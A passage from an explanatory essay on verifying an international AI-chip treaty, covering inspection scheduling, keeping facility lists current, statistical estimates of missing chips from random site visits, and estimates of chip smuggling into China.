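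After the week is over, though, the state knows that nobody will come until the next year. If visits are scattered over the year, the state still faces some risk of inspection, at least until the quota runs out. Scattered visits also need one team instead of 20, since 20 visits a year is one every two and a half weeks. Doing all the visits in a single week keeps the state from trucking chips from an inspected site to one still awaiting inspection, but serial numbers already deal with most of that problem.

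Scattered visits are harder to organise if inspectors draw each site just before they travel. Avenhaus and Krieger leave out plans that inspectors revise during the year, because authorities would struggle to carry them out. A chip inspectorate could fix its dates in advance and leave only the destinations open. It wouldn't need to know whether it had already missed a violation, because in the model in *Recursive Inspection Games*, under reasonable assumptions about what each side gains, the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded.

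### How fast the list goes out of date

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a year-old list covers 30 percent of present capacity. Growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold over the past year, according to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a year-old list would now cover 38 percent. It isn't clear whether the slowdown will last. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further decline in sales growth, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

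Much of the new capacity goes into sites that are already on the list, because companies open large data centers in phases. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 with those for November 2026. In Epoch AI's newest list, which has 99 sites, the estimate for Colossus 2 is about 1.475 million H100e, higher than in the table.

| Site | December 2025 (H100e) | November 2026 (H100e) | Growth |
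|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 250,000 | 1,019,000 | 4.1-fold |
| Colossus 2 | 280,000 | 1,112,000 | 4.0-fold |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 769,000 | 2.1-fold |
| New Carlisle | 470,000 | 818,000 | 1.7-fold |

An old list would still give the right chances in a draw by size if every site grew at the same rate, since each site's share would stay the same, but real growth is uneven. Inspectors using the December list would have treated New Carlisle as nearly twice the size of Abilene, although Abilene had become the larger of the two. In the example country, a site that grew from 20,000 chips to 80,000 during the year would keep its old 15 percent chance of a visit, just as if the state had understated its size, even though the state had reported honestly.

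Entirely new sites also keep coming. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for data centers of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026, though companies won't build all of them. Epoch AI's list grew from 13 sites in November 2025 to 96 a year later, mainly because its researchers widened their search, so its growth is a poor guide to how fast new sites appear.

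An inspectorate's list of facilities would have to include the places that hold chips before they are installed in a data center. Otherwise, a state could keep chips out of the sample by leaving them "awaiting installation". Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Between a fifth and two fifths of the capacity sold may therefore have been in warehouses, in transit or in half-assembled servers.

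### Rules for adding sites

A new site should join the list on a fixed date, such as the first day of each quarter, because a state that could choose the date would wait until after the year's last draw. Inspectors should draw from the latest list. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a list that the state updates every 90 days, as the MIRI draft requires, still covers 79 percent of capacity just before each update.

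A treaty could require states to declare a data center when construction begins, long before any chips arrive. This would give inspectors plenty of warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Outsiders can check such declarations, at least for big sites. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

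Each new site should then get a baseline visit, a first inspection that later ones will be compared with. Inspectors would walk the boundary, compare the rooms with the floor plan, and check serial numbers both from list to floor and from floor to list. A site that opens in phases needs more than one baseline visit. If a new one were required whenever capacity had roughly doubled since the last, Colossus 2 would have had three between October 2025 and the end of 2026. Each new site should also enter the ordinary draw at once, because otherwise its operator would know that the baseline visit was the last for a while.

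A data center shouldn't count as a new site when its tenant changes. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with roughly 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. If a deal like that created a new entry, the state could erase a site's inspection history by signing a lease.

Baseline visits to new data centers could use up the year's quota. Suppose the example country doubles, with ten large sites, 30 medium ones and 160 small ones. Baselines at only the new large and medium sites would take all 20 of the year's visits, so the treaty would have to count them separately. The number of ordinary visits would also have to grow. If it stayed at 20, a medium site's annual chance of a visit would fall from 60 to 20 percent and a small site's from 7.5 to 2.5 percent. Raising it to 40 would restore the earlier chances. A treaty that ties the number of visits to declared chips would make that adjustment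 automatically.

### Going back to the same sites

Inspectors who want to know whether mismatches are becoming more common can learn more by returning to some of last year's sites than by drawing 20 new ones. Differences between sites would otherwise blur the comparison. Survey statisticians call this an overlapping sample. If inspectors keep a share P of the sites and r is the correlation between a site's results in the two years, the variance of the estimated change is about

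1 − P × r

times what two separate samples would give. If they keep half the sites and r is 0.8, which is a guess, the standard error of the change falls by 23 percent. For an average over several years, fresh sites are more useful, because a repeat visit partly repeats what inspectors already know.

In the example country, this overlap occurs without planning. If inspectors make separate draws by size in two successive years, they visit all five large sites both times, along with an average of five or six of the same medium ones. About 11 of the 20 sites are therefore the same in both years, and the state can't tell in advance which medium sites will be repeated. Small sites are almost never drawn two years in a row.

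Repeat visits also expose removals that a single visit would miss. A state that takes 40,000 chips from a large site could delete them from its declaration at the same time, and every chip on the new list would be in its rack. At a growing site, new deliveries would hide the drop in the total. Inspectors should also sample chips from the sealed list they received the year before. For each one, the operator would have to show the chip, a record of its transfer or a certificate of destruction. If a tenth of the chips on the old list had gone without explanation, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them 99 percent of the time.

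Inspectors can do part of this from a desk. They would draw 300 serial numbers from last year's national list and ask the state to prove that each is on this year's list or has a certificate. If the state had deleted 40,000 of the 4 million serial numbers, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing.

### Chips that retire or change hands

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because it thinks they make little difference. The hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifetime is disputed, and most of the stock is less than two years old. Even a small number of retired chips matters to inspectors, because a state could report working chips as scrap. If the example country retired 5 percent of its chips a year, that would be 200,000 chips, five times as many as in the 40,000-chip diversion.

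The operator could store retired chips under seal until inspectors came to watch their destruction. Before the shredding, inspectors would check 300 randomly chosen serial numbers and attest some of the chips that still worked, because otherwise the state could shred replicas.

A resold chip could drop out of the seller's list without appearing on the buyer's. To prevent that, the seller should stay responsible for it until the buyer's site declares it, much as Belfield proposes for the last recorded holder. Sales abroad need matching records in two countries, and existing trade records don't match well. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. It considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs totals can reveal such a gap but can't identify the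 chips involved, so a treaty would need both governments to report each sale by serial number.

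## What does a sample say about the total number of missing chips?

Comparing two years' registers shows which chips are no longer listed. Random visits can also provide an estimate of how many declared chips are missing across the country, including at sites that nobody visited. With 20 visits a year, the estimate's margin of error is often larger than the number actually missing.

### Dividing by the chance of a visit

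The usual method dates from 1952, when the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it. Inspectors take the loss at each site they visited, divide it by that site's chance of a visit, and add up the results:

estimated total = L_1/v_1 + L_2/v_2 + … (visited sites only)

L_i is the number of chips missing at site i, and v_i is the chance that inspectors visit that site. Under the example country's PPS draw, the same loss affects the estimated total very differently depending on where inspectors find it.

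| Site | Chance of a visit | 5,000 missing chips count as |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 100% | 5,000 |
| Medium | 60% | about 8,300 |
| Small | 7.5% | about 67,000 |

A loss at a small site adds so much to the estimate because inspectors visit only about one small site in 13. A small site missing 5,000 chips adds 67,000 to the estimate in the 7.5 percent of years when inspectors visit it and nothing in other years, so it adds 5,000 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average, whichever sites the chips are missing from.

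Inspectors don't check every chip at a site, so they estimate L_i by multiplying the share of checked chips that were missing by the number declared. In the self-weighting design, every chip has the same 1 in 8,889 chance of being checked, so the national estimate is the number of chips inspectors found to be missing, multiplied by 8,889.

Innocent mismatches are scaled up by the same factor as missing chips. If the register is 90 days out of date, inspectors making 450 checks in an honest country will find at least one innocent mismatch in 39 percent of years. Each unresolved mismatch adds 8,889 chips to the estimated loss, so inspectors should finish their inquiries before they calculate a total.

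### How one small site swings the total

Suppose the state has emptied four small sites, so that 40,000 chips are missing. In 73 percent of years, inspectors visit none of the four and the estimate is zero. In 24 percent, they visit one and the estimate is 133,333. In the other 3 percent, they visit two or more and the estimate is at least 266,667. The estimates average 40,000, the true number, but no year's estimate is close to that.

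*Inference for two-stage sampling designs* (2018) separates the variance of such an estimate into a part due to the choice of sites and a part due to the choice of items inside them. If only one site has a loss, the two parts are

between sites: L² × (1 − v) / v

within the site: W / v

where W is the variance of the inspectors' estimate for that site alone, roughly N²d(1 − d)/m for a site with N chips, a share d missing and m checks. If several sites have losses, the parts add up across sites, with a correction for pairs because the number of visits is fixed. The correction is small when few sites have losses. When every site has lost the same share, it cancels the between-site part completely.

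The table gives the square roots of the two parts for four ways of losing 40,000 chips. The last column is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is less than the sum of the other two columns.

| Where the chips are missing | Error from the choice of sites | Error from the checks inside | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent from every site | 0 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
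| 10 percent from one large site | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Half of one medium site | 33,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Four small sites emptied | 70,000 | 0 | 70,000 |

Ten times as many checks at the same 20 sites would cut the figures in the third column to about a third and leave the second column unchanged. Only visiting more sites, or giving small sites a higher chance of a visit, would help in the bottom row.

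Inspectors have to estimate the standard error from the same visits they use to estimate the total. *Inference for two-stage sampling in spatial surveys* (2026) gives a formula that is right on average if every pair of sites could be sampled together and inspectors make at least two checks at each site they visit. Drawing sites at fixed steps along a sorted list can break the first condition, because inspectors never visit both of two small sites that always lie within one step of each other. In the 73 percent of years when inspectors visit none of the emptied sites, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the standard error does not show that they missed the loss.

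Statisticians sometimes limit the weights to make such estimates less variable. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) sets a threshold and replaces very small selection chances with larger ones in the calculation. If inspectors treated a small site's chance as 15 percent instead of 7.5, an emptied small site would count as 67,000 missing chips instead of 133,000, and the standard error in the bottom row would fall from 70,000 to 35,000. The average estimate would also fall, from the true 40,000 to 20,000. That bias may be acceptable in a survey of farms, but an inspectorate shouldn't accept it, because the formula would systematically understate losses at the sites where a state is least likely to be caught. Giving small sites a minimum chance of 10 percent in the actual draw also lowers the weights, without the bias.

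Whichever estimation method they use, inspectors who find 5,000 chips missing at a small site have established only that those 5,000 are missing. The 67,000 figure is an inference about what other small sites probably look like, and it would be a weak basis for accusing a government.

### When every chip is in its rack

The most common result of a year's inspections would probably be that inspectors found no missing chips. The estimated total would then be zero with an estimated error of zero, which isn't useful, so inspectors have to work out how many chips could have been missing without their noticing.

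If every site has lost the same share of its chips, inspectors who check m chips and find none missing can be 95 percent confident that the missing share is below about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 450 checks, the limit is 0.67 percent, or about 27,000 chips out of 4 million.

Now suppose the state emptied whole small sites, each of which has a 92.5 percent chance of being left alone. The chance that inspectors miss all of k emptied sites is about 0.925^k, which reaches 5 percent at k = 38. So the same clean year is compatible with the loss of 380,000 chips. (With a fixed number of visits, the exact figure is a few sites lower.)

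| How the state took the chips | Loss that a clean year leaves possible | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| Same share from every site | 27,000 | 5% |
| All from one large site | 26,000 | 5% |
| Three medium sites emptied | 240,000 | 6% |
| 38 small sites emptied | 380,000 | 5% |

The 27,000 and 380,000 figures are both correct, each for a different pattern of loss, but the sample can't show which pattern applies. Survey statisticians would normally correct for clustering with the design effect, but that requires knowing how alike the chips at one site are, which can't be estimated from a sample with no missing chips.

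The inspectorate should report the larger number as its upper limit on diversion, because the state chooses where to divert chips from, and a state that knew the treaty's terms would choose small sites. The smaller number, 27,000, is still worth publishing as a measure of the register's quality, since honest errors and unrecorded repairs probably occur at much the same rate everywhere. Publishing only the smaller number would be a serious mistake, because it would imply that the inspections had ruled out losses they had little chance of detecting.

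Governments might object to a report every year that 380,000 of an honest country's chips could be missing. The figure falls as clean years accumulate. After five clean years, with a fresh sample drawn each year, only seven or eight emptied small sites could have escaped detection, or under 80,000 chips. This lower figure covers only chips that were missing for all five years, since a chip that left and came back leaves no trace. Giving every site at least a 10 percent chance of being selected would lower the one-year figure to about 280,000.

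The limit would be far worse without PPS. If inspectors drew 20 sites with equal probability, the state could empty all five large sites and seven medium ones, 2.56 million chips in all, and still have an almost 6 percent chance of a clean year.

Checks that miss some fakes also raise the limits. If inspectors accept half the fakes they see, the 27,000 limit doubles. The 380,000 limit hardly changes, because 15 checks in a hall full of replicas would almost certainly expose at least one, unless all the replicas were good enough to pass.

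### Sites and visits that have no weight

*Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) states that the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is right on average if every unit's chance of selection is above zero. A building that is not on the state's list has no chance of selection, so the estimate cannot account for chips inside it. If the example country kept 100,000 undeclared chips in a secret hall, the estimate, its standard error and both limits would be the same as if the hall did not exist.

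If inspectors sampled from Epoch AI's database, they could roughly double the loss they estimated for its sites to get a worldwide figure, since the database covers about half of the world's capacity. But that coverage is so uncertain that the multiplier could be anything from 1.3 to 3.3. Scaling up also assumes that unlisted sites lose chips at the same rate as listed ones, and nobody has evidence for that.

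Inspectors can find undeclared chips inside a declared site by picking chips on the floor and checking that they are on the declared list. Weighting works the same way for these chips as for missing ones, so 2,000 extra chips at a small site would count as about 27,000 in the national total.

Visits that follow a tip also have no weight. Chiba and Morikawa state the usual assumption that, once the known facts about each unit are taken into account, selection does not depend on the thing being measured. Selection by risk score satisfies this if inspectors calculate the scores from known facts and publish the resulting chances of selection. A whistleblower's call does not, because the missing chips are the reason for the call. Suppose the state has emptied one small site and a tip leads inspectors there. If they enter the visit in the formula as though the site had been drawn in the sample,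 they will estimate that 133,333 chips are missing when the true number is 10,000.

Inspectors should add the loss at such a site to the total without scaling it up, take the site off the list, and estimate the rest of the country from the random visits alone. Alleva and colleagues describe a similar approach for coronavirus infections. Their earlier design sampled known cases and their contacts, where infections were most common, and separately sampled everyone else. Most of the infected people in the sample came from the first group, but the estimated total would have been wrong without the second. For chips, the equivalent of contacts might be other buyers who used the same broker.

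### Estimating smuggling from the cases that came to light

Nobody has drawn a random sample of exported chips, so estimates of smuggling into China start from the cases that became public. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

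Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 280,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

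Epoch AI's last step is the same division that Horvitz and Thompson used, with a detection rate in place of the chance of a visit. An inspectorate sets the chance of a visit, but Epoch AI had to guess the detection rate. Its median guess was about 25 percent, influenced by studies of tax evasion (25 percent detected) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, and a footnote gives 10 to 60. For every 100,000 chips known to be smuggled, a rate of 10 percent implies a total of 1 million and a rate of 80 percent implies 125,000. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who compares smuggling to an iceberg. Known cases set a minimum, and the total depends on whether 50 or 90 percent is hidden.

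Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 H100e, much as one small site can dominate an estimate from a sample. The Megaspeed entry is the gap between its recorded imports and Nvidia's count. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of those chips were diverted. Grunewald also cites a press report that about 240,000 banned chips reached China through other companies, and it's unclear how many of them overlap with Megaspeed's. Removing the Megaspeed entry or adding the chips in the press report would be a large change to the original list.

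Epoch AI's other method estimates sales in China's grey market. It multiplies the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The median estimate is 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the diversion cases.

Other estimates are in the same range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, simulated small orders by shell companies and large ones by front companies posing as cloud providers. Its median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure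 for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three would be off in the same direction.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, use more independent evidence. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, compares the chips that leave factories with the data centers reported outside China, and concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.2 kilowatts each, that would power about 1.25 million H100s. The figure is from December 2026, so it should be higher than Epoch AI's, which stops a year earlier. They also report that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they were shipped. The customs category also includes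 ordinary servers, though the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for units that came through Indonesia and Malaysia suggests that many of them held AI chips.

### What a random sample would add

A random sample of chips could replace the guessed detection rate with a measured one. Suppose buyers in Southeast Asia have received a million chips and the exporters have every serial number. BIS sends return requests for 450 chips chosen at random, and the owners can't produce 45. The estimated missing share is 10 percent, with a 90 percent interval of about 7.7 to 12.3 percent, or 77,000 to 123,000 chips. The top of that interval is 1.6 times the bottom, compared with 5.5 times for Epoch AI's interval.

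BIS could then look up the 45 missing chips in the files of known smuggling cases. If 15 of them were there, BIS would estimate that investigators had detected about a third of the smuggling in the region, with an interval of roughly 22 to 45 percent. The comparison needs serial numbers for the chips in each case, but the published accounts mostly give only quantities and prices.

This is a form of capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish. They net some fish, mark them, release them and net again. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was about a third of the lake. In general,

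total = (first list × second list) / number on both

The formula works only if the two lists are independent, which a random draw ensures. Reported cases are not independent, because a journalist who finds a reseller often finds the supplier as well. The estimate from Epoch AI's two tables depends heavily on how much they overlap. The diversion cases cover about 157,000 chips and the itemised resale cases about 33,000. Five cases, with about 9,300 chips, are in both tables, which would put the total near 560,000. But Epoch AI notes that some of the other 24,000 resale chips may have come from the Supermicro scheme or another known one. If all of them did, the formula gives 157,000, the number already in the diversion table.

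A sample of exported chips would leave out any chip missing from the records it draws from. One confined to Southeast Asia would miss chips re-exported from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. It would also show that a chip was missing, but not where it had gone. Checking every chip remotely, by timing signals between chips and trusted servers, would avoid sampling error. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than this method. But a chip that doesn't respond could be in China or stored in a box, so an estimate based on these signals would also be uncertain.

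Under a treaty, a random sample of declared sites would measure only the chips missing from those sites. The number of chips that the state never declared would have to be estimated by taking the makers' total output and subtracting everything that all states had declared or certified as destroyed. Makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a 3 percent error in that total would shift the estimate by 600,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled into China. The inspectorate should publish the two estimates separately, because the margin of error on the first comes from random sampling with known probabilities and the margin on the second comes from judgements about factory output.
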